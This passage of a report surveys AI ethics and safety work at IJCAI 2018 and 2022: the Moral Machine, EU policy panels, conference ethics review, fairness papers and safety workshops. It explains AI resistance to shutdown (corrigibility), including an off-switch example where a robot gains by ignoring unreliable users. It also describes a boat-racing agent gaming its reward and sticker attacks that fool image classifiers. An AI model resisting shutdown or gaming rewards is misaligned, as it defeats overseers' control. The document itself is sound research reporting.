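Countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern group, which included much of Latin America. In countries with greater economic inequality, respondents distinguished more sharply between rich and poor characters. The respondents were volunteers, many of them young, male and university-educated, so the averages may not represent whole populations.

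The main objection was that a popular preference can still be wrong. Few people would want a car to save an executive over a homeless person just because most visitors to a website chose to. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. That rule conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

Another problem was that visitors had to choose one group or the other and could not ask for equal treatment. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), most people chose it. The original preferences may partly reflect the choices the site offered.

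Awad and colleagues argued that experts and governments need to know where their rules conflict with public opinion, because people who reject the rules may refuse to use the cars. They did not propose to program cars by majority vote. Their argument is a good reason to collect the data, but it does not help a regulator decide which preferences to follow and which to overrule. The German commission had settled the question of age without any survey.

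### Two panels on European AI

Ten minutes after his keynote, Tegmark was due on IJCAI's panel *The Future of AI in Europe*. The other panellists were Khalil Rouhana of the European Commission, the Swedish digital minister Peter Eriksson, Barry O'Sullivan of EurAI, Morten Irgens of CLAIRE, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Bazmi Hussein of the engineering company ABB. CLAIRE was a new network of European AI laboratories that wanted more public money for research.

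A second session that afternoon presented the strategy the Commission had announced on 25 April. The Commission planned to spend €1.5 billion on AI from 2018 to 2020 and hoped that combined public and private investment would reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. It also promised to publish ethics guidelines and to help workers whose jobs would change. Cécile Huet of the Commission spoke, followed by O'Sullivan and the heads of two industry associations, one for robotics and one for data. The organisers invited researchers to apply for EU funding and to join the European AI Alliance, a forum for discussing AI policy.

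The two industry associations had also held an open session that morning on a planned European platform for sharing AI tools and data. euRobotics' *The Future European AI Ecosystem and on demand platform* (2018) offered panel places to anyone who represented part of the community and could bring one or two core ideas. Outsiders could attend with a $100 industry pass. The Commission funded the platform from January 2019 as the AI4EU project.

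Two of the panellists, O'Sullivan and Rossi, sat on the Commission's expert group and helped write the ethics guidelines. The group published them in April 2019 and made "trustworthy AI" the standard term in European policy.

### Three papers on safety and ethics

Two surveys and one technical paper in the Stockholm proceedings show how researchers approached safety and ethics before large language models dominated the field.

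In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter (2018) collected research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. They compared the research agendas of several organisations and grouped the problems they found. These included value specification (how to give a system a goal that matches what people want) and corrigibility (a system letting people correct it or switch it off).

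Corrigibility is difficult because a system cannot reach its goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. One proposal in the survey was to adjust the reward so that the system expects the same amount whether or not people shut it down. The system then gains nothing by resisting, but it also has no reason to keep the off switch working. Everitt and colleagues also reviewed predictions of when AGI would arrive and the few public policies that dealt with it. By the time Jiaming Ji and colleagues published a much longer survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), researchers could test many of these problems on language models.

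Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh (2018) dealt with a narrower problem in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. A robot carrying out a task may change things its user cares about but never mentioned. Their robot treats every such change as forbidden until the user permits it. Users will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot has to choose the few that matter most.

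Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel across a room and may ask the user one question. It can go around the edge in 10 minutes and disturb nothing, cross the carpet in 4 minutes and leave it dirty, or move a vase out of the way and take 6 minutes. The robot does not know which changes the user would accept, so it works out how long the delivery would take in each case.

| What the user would accept | Ask about carpet | Ask about vase | Time lost by asking about carpet | Time lost by asking about vase |
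|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 min | 6 min | 0 | 2 |
| Carpet only | 4 min | 10 min | 0 | 6 |
| Vase only | 10 min | 6 min | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 min | 10 min | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give the regret, which is the time lost compared with asking the better question. Asking about the carpet loses at most 4 minutes and asking about the vase at most 6, so the robot asks about the carpet. This is the minimax-regret choice, the one with the smallest worst-case regret. The robot does not need to estimate how likely the user is to say yes.

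The number of combinations grows quickly with many objects and several questions. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number by ignoring changes that no best plan would use. For example, if moving a lamp opened only a 12-minute route, the robot would never ask about the lamp. They proved that their method finds the minimax-regret question, and in simulations it was much faster than a more exhaustive search.

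The method assumes that the robot starts with a complete list of the things it might change and an accurate model of the room. The robot cannot ask about a scratch on the floor if scratches are not on the list. The same three researchers extended the work in 2020 to cases where the robot has no safe plan until it gets permission, while Turner and others developed methods that penalise side effects without asking the user.

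*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, by Han Yu and colleagues (2018), reviewed machine ethics papers from the main AI conferences and sorted them into four areas: tools for exploring moral dilemmas (such as the Moral Machine), methods for one system to make ethical decisions, methods for groups to make them together, and ethics in interactions between people and AI.

In the third area, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues tried to turn Moral Machine data into decisions. Their program learned a model of each respondent's preferences. For each new dilemma, it predicted how each person would vote and combined the votes. This goes further than Awad and colleagues did, and the objection about popular preferences applies to it in full. Later developers of language models mostly took a different approach. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, Anthropic trained a model to follow a written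 list of principles.

### Workshops and tutorials

Of the 65 workshops that IJCAI listed for the joint programme, five (8%) had titles clearly about ethics or safety. They covered fairness and explainability, goal specification for reinforcement learning, deep learning in safety-critical engineering, privacy, and trust.

The figure understates the interest in fairness and explainability because that entry combined separate meetings on explainable AI, on whether people can interpret models, and on fairness and accountability. Counting these separately would give seven workshops out of 67, or 10%.

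Goal specification is the practical side of the value specification problem in Everitt and colleagues' survey. A system trained by reinforcement learning pursues the reward its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they meant. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and scored more than human players without finishing the race.

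AEGAP (2018), a workshop on general AI, also touched on safety. Its organisers wrote in the call for papers that they wanted AI that understands its users' values, and they listed risks among the topics. Two of the organisers worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most of the other topics were about designing and testing general systems, so the workshop is not among the five.

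Six of the 29 tutorials (21%) dealt with related subjects, a higher share. They included adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to fool a system), AI and the law, interpretable deep learning, and how to verify autonomous systems. One on computational social choice and "moral artificial intelligence" covered ways of combining many people's preferences, the approach Noothigattu and colleagues had taken. The last tutorial to start, at 16:00 on Sunday, was "Machines that Know Right and Can Not Do Wrong", on machine ethics.

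## Ethics review, safety and trustworthy AI in Vienna

### The trial ethics review

For Vienna, IJCAI asked reviewers to look out for ethical problems as well as judging a paper's scientific quality. The call for papers by IJCAI described this as a trial of a "light-weight" policy. The organisers wanted to learn how common ethical problems were and to help authors think about their own work. The review worked as follows:

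1. Authors could include an ethics statement in their paper.
2. Reviewers and area chairs flagged papers with ethical problems in a section of the review form.
3. The Ethics Chair, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, examined the flagged papers. Walsh had organised the 2017 open letter on autonomous weapons.
4. Normally, the authors then had to add a discussion of the problem and of ways to reduce it.
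5. In rare cases, the program chair, Luc De Raedt, could reject the paper on Walsh's advice.

The ethics statement covered problems in the research itself and its likely effects on society. IJCAI recommended one for papers that used sensitive data or dealt with sensitive tasks, but did not require it. The statement counted towards the seven-page limit, leaving less room for results or references.

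IJCAI did not yet have its own code of ethics. In the meantime, it asked that research benefit society, avoid harm, be honest and fair, and respect privacy and intellectual property. It cited the codes of two professional societies, ACM and AAAI, as examples of these principles.

The call set two thresholds for flagging a paper. Reviewers were to report "glaring violations of ethical principles", but the form would include a question about "any serious ethical concerns". A study that used medical records without permission would meet both. A sound method for recognising faces in a crowd breaks no rule, but a reviewer might worry about its use for surveillance. The usual remedy, an extra paragraph, suits the second case better because it can warn readers about surveillance. In the first case, the patients would still not have given their consent.

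### From trial to standing policy

IJCAI promised to report the trial's lessons at a special meeting in Vienna. The programme lists no meeting on ethics, so the report may have come at the 45-minute annual business meeting, which was open to the public. No written account of the lessons has surfaced, and there seems to be no public record of how many papers reviewers flagged, how many authors had to revise, or whether De Raedt rejected any papers on ethical grounds.

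NeurIPS, a larger machine learning conference, did publish figures. Its reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022, or 4.37% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023). At that rate, Vienna's reviewers would have flagged about 198 of the 4,537 main-track papers, which is a lot for one Ethics Chair. The real number was probably lower if reviewers flagged only glaring violations.

NeurIPS also had more people to do ethics reviews. NeurIPS (2022) described a group of ethics reviewers with expertise in areas such as discrimination, privacy, legal compliance and research integrity. Authors and technical reviewers could read the ethics reviews and discuss them. Some flagged papers turned out to have no ethical problem, which is a reason to check before asking for changes.

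IJCAI kept its ethics review procedure without publishing an evaluation. In its 2023 call, it no longer described the review as a trial, and Walsh stayed on as Ethics Chair. In its 2025 call, IJCAI began calling the review "streamlined" and added that authors must use datasets responsibly, respecting privacy, copyright and informed consent. IJCAI repeated this policy almost word for word for the joint conference in Bremen, where the ethics statement was still optional.

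IJCAI now has a formal ethics code, which it lacked in 2022. It adapted the text from the 2023 guidelines of CVPR, a computer vision conference. IJCAI asks authors to consider whether their work could directly help someone to injure living beings, violate human rights, extend harmful surveillance, damage the environment or deceive people. Authors who use data about people should also consider consent, bias and whether an oversight board has approved any experiments.

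Under the code, a paper with a direct potential for harm "should include a discussion" of that harm, while the calls only recommend a statement. An author with a ready-to-use surveillance tool could therefore leave out the statement under the 2026 call, but doing so would go against the code. The code also sends flagged papers to an ethics committee, rather than to the Ethics Chair as the calls do.

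According to the code, reviewing papers one at a time also has limits. Most AI papers present general methods, and effects on society often come from many papers together. A reviewer can recognise a harmful application more easily than a small improvement in a method that will later make such applications possible.

### Fairness and social good in the papers

The main track had a separate area for AI ethics, trust and fairness. The proceedings list more than 20 papers in it (IJCAI, 2022). Many are about attacks on AI systems and defences against them, while others deal with explanations, privacy and fair treatment.

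In one of these papers, *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Elias Benussi and colleagues worked on proving that a network treats similar people alike. They called a network fair if, for any two people *x* and *x′* who differ by at most ε, its outputs differ by at most δ:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ δ whenever *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε

Suppose a bank's network gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the bank allows the scores of similar applicants to differ by at most δ = 0.05. If two similar applicants can receive 0.70 and 0.58, the network is unfair by this definition. Testing a few thousand pairs might miss such a case, so Benussi and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the difference for all possible pairs of similar applicants. They replaced the curved functions inside the network with straight-line bounds, which let a standard optimisation program find the limit.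 The network is fair if the limit is below δ, but a limit above δ is inconclusive because the bounds exaggerate the difference.

The method worked on four datasets widely used in fairness research. Adding the same calculation to training also produced much fairer networks than earlier methods did. The guarantee depends on *d*, the measure of how different two people are. If *d* treats applicants from different neighbourhoods as very different, the network can score them differently and still pass, even where neighbourhood is closely correlated with ethnic origin.

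Vienna also had a special track called AI for Good, for work on the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. According to IJCAI, the track accepted 33 contributions, two of which were projects rather than finished research. Each project invited other researchers to help with a problem related to one of the goals, and the organisers planned to present the results at later conferences. The track also held a project forum on 25 July, before the main programme began.

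One of the papers was *Forecasting the Number of Tenants At-Risk of Formal Eviction*, by Maryam Tabar and colleagues, who worked with a non-profit in Dallas. Their model predicted how many tenants in each small census area would face eviction proceedings the following month. It was more accurate than the methods they compared it with and also worked in areas that had supplied no eviction records for training. Such forecasts could help a charity decide where to send advisers. However, court records do not include tenants who leave after an informal threat, so the charity could overlook areas where such threats are common.

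IJCAI continued the track under slightly different names. In 2023, IJCAI's *Call for papers AI and Social Good* invited research papers and project proposals, and described collaboration across disciplines and with charities, community groups or government agencies as essential. Bremen also had a track on AI for social good.

### Three panels and a draft law

The first of three policy panels, on 26 July, was about digital humanism, a movement that wants human rights and human needs to shape technology. Its founding text is the Vienna Manifesto of 2019, which says that people must continue to make decisions that could affect human rights. Hannes Werthner of TU Wien, who had helped start the movement, moderated the panel. The panellists included Walsh and Carles Sierra, EurAI's president. The subjects went beyond AI and included web monopolies, national sovereignty, privacy and work.

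The second panel, the next morning, asked what "AI made in Europe" meant and whether it mattered. The European Commission wanted AI that people could trust and wanted Europe to lead in research and business. The panel was to discuss whether this approach would bring technological leadership and how to turn research into products. Barry O'Sullivan chaired it, and the panellists were Holger Hoos, Michela Milano, Francesca Rossi and Michael Wooldridge. O'Sullivan and Rossi had also been on the European panel in Stockholm. That panel had included a Commission official and a Swedish minister, while all the panellists on this one were researchers.

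By then Europe's plans included a law, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who can get credit. It also required most chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine. In July 2022 the European Parliament and the national governments were still working out their positions on the draft. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages that run beyond 2026.

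The third panel, that afternoon, combined trustworthy AI and AI for Good. Rossi moderated, and the panellists were Sierra, Virginia Dignum and Milind Tambe. IJCAI described the ideal as using trustworthy methods to solve social problems, but the two aims can conflict. In Dallas, for example, a more complex model might identify more of the at-risk tenants but be harder for a charity to explain. The panel also planned to discuss how to keep such projects funded and how to expand them.

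### Three safety workshops

Vienna and Stockholm each had five workshops with titles clearly about ethics or safety, out of 32 in Vienna (16%) and 65 in Stockholm (8%). The two programmes differed in scope, since Stockholm's included workshops from ICML and AAMAS. Vienna's five were AISafety, Safe RL, AIofAI, one on explainable AI and one on trustworthy federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

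AISafety brought AI researchers together with engineers who assess the safety of machines such as aircraft and cars. It ran on 24 and 25 July and published its own proceedings, according to researchr's *ijcai 2022* bibliography. The eight editors included John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the weapons pledge in Stockholm.

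*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a paper for the workshop by Yi Qi and colleagues, adapted a method from the chemical industry. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow or too much. Qi and colleagues asked similar questions about machines that contain a trained network, at three levels: the whole machine, the process of building the network, and the network's internal behaviour.

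In an underwater robot, for example, "no detection" at the top level could mean that the robot hits a pipe it failed to detect. At the second level, the cause might be that the developers had no training images from murky water. The engineers could then collect such images or add sonar. Qi and colleagues applied the method to an underwater vehicle in a case study and showed how to trace connections between the levels. They did not test whether the method finds more hazards than other methods or prevents accidents.

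The Safe RL workshop dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a program can do damage while it is still learning. In their call for papers for the next workshop at IJCAI, in 2023, the organisers defined safety broadly to include avoiding harm to the system and its surroundings, serious financial or social costs, and violations of legal or ethical norms.

Floris den Hengst (2022) presented a method in Vienna called Planning for Potential, which he and three colleagues also published as a journal article. Designers write down rules, and the program works out which actions are still allowed at each point. A program that recommends financial products might have to ask about a customer's debts before it can suggest a loan, even as an experiment.

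Rules like this can slow learning, because the program has to complete several steps before it earns any reward. The method therefore gives a bonus for progress, based on the number of steps that remain. If that number falls from three to two, the program gains one point, and if it goes back to three, the program loses the point. Going in circles earns nothing, so the program cannot do what the boat in OpenAI's racing game did and collect points without finishing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form do not change which behaviour is best.

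In a simple grid world and a product recommender, Planning for Potential learned faster than all the methods den Hengst and colleagues compared it with. Its safety depends on its rules, so if nobody writes one about customers who have just lost their jobs, the program can experiment on them.

AIofAI, in its second year, was about the adverse impacts and collateral effects of AI. These include harm from systems that work exactly as their users want, such as programs for making fake videos. A main-track paper by Run Wang and colleagues, *Anti-Forgery*, proposed a defence against such harm. Before posting a photo of their face, people would make slight colour changes that viewers hardly notice but spoil any fake made from the photo. Earlier defences of this kind had failed when a forger cleaned up the image first, but the new changes survived the clean-up method that Wang and colleagues tested.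 This kind of defence does not protect photos already online.

### Stuart Russell on keeping control

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, received IJCAI's Award for Research Excellence and gave his lecture on the last afternoon. IJCAI cited his work on combining logic with probability, on making good decisions with limited computing time, and on learning and inference under uncertainty. It did not mention safety in the citation, although Russell was one of the best-known researchers warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

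Russell spoke about safety at a public event the day before, on the topic "AI and the problem of control". VCLA, a research centre at TU Wien, organised the event with its sister centre CAIML. VCLA's *LogicLounge 2022 with Stuart J. Russell* (2022) announced a free talk about Russell's book *Human Compatible* at a restaurant on Karlsplatz. TU Wien CAIML's *AI and Algorithms* (2022) later reported that the radio journalist Sarah Kriesche interviewed Russell and that almost 30 people came.

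*Human Compatible* argues that researchers have built AI wrongly, by giving machines fixed goals. A more capable machine will pursue a badly written goal more effectively, and it may resist being switched off. Everitt and colleagues had surveyed this second problem, known as the corrigibility problem, in Stockholm. Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences, are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

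*The Off-Switch Game*, his 2017 IJCAI paper with three colleagues, had shown why uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of helping its user (worth 10 points) and a 40% chance of doing harm (minus 10). The user knows which would happen and can switch the robot off.

| Robot's choice | If the action helps (60%) | If it harms (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
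| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and let the user decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting the user decide, so it has a reason to leave the off switch working. If it were certain that the action helped, it would expect 10 points either way and gain nothing by letting the user decide.

The argument is weaker if users make mistakes. In this example, if the user chooses wrongly 40% of the time, letting the user decide is worth only 2 points, the same as acting at once. With a less reliable user, the robot would do better to ignore the switch. Russell's approach therefore needs machines that remain uncertain about what people want but treat people's judgement as reliable enough to defer to.

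Much of the discussion at the event was about AI already in use, such as targeted advertising, credit scoring and self-driving cars. The CAIML article mentions existing rules that a person's ethnic origin must not affect their credit rating and that some chatbots must identify themselves as machines. California had such a law for bots that sell things, while the EU's chatbot rule was still in the draft AI Act. According to the article, Russell was critical of how people use AI but would call himself an optimist.

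### Attacks and explanations

Bo Li, of the University of Illinois, received the Computers and Thought Award for young researchers. Her citation was much closer to safety than Russell's, recognising her for showing how attackers can fool AI models, developing mathematical guarantees against such attacks, and working on privacy.

In 2018 Li and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that an image classifier would take it for a different sign, while people could still recognise it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* reports that the stickers fooled the classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Training a classifier on examples like these helps, but an attacker can try a different pattern. A mathematical guarantee covers every possible change to an image up to a certain size, but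 a few stickers can alter an image more than many guarantees allow.

Two keynotes dealt with explaining what AI systems do. Tim Miller called his talk "Are the Inmates Still Running the Asylum?", and its full title combines the titles of two of his papers. In the first, from 2017, Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg argued that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users. They found that few papers in the field drew on research about how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and they expect one or two main reasons instead of a full list of causes.

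In the second paper, published in 2023, a year after the talk, Miller argued that even a good explanation may not help if it comes with a recommendation. A doctor who reads "this mole is probably cancer, for these reasons" may accept the advice without thinking or ignore it. Miller suggested that the system give no recommendation and instead show the evidence for and against each diagnosis the doctor chooses to consider. This keeps the doctor involved, but it takes longer, and the evidence can still be wrong.

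Mihaela van der Schaar, of the University of Cambridge, spoke about interpretability in medicine, or how people can understand the way a model reaches its results. One method from her group, which Jonathan Crabbé and colleagues published as *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), explains a prediction by comparing the patient with others the doctor chooses. It might show that the model treats a new patient as 70% like one earlier patient and 30% like another, and which features make them similar. A doctor who knows both earlier cases can judge whether the comparison makes sense. The method also measures how much of the new case the chosen patients don't account for, so the doctor can tell when none of them is a good match.
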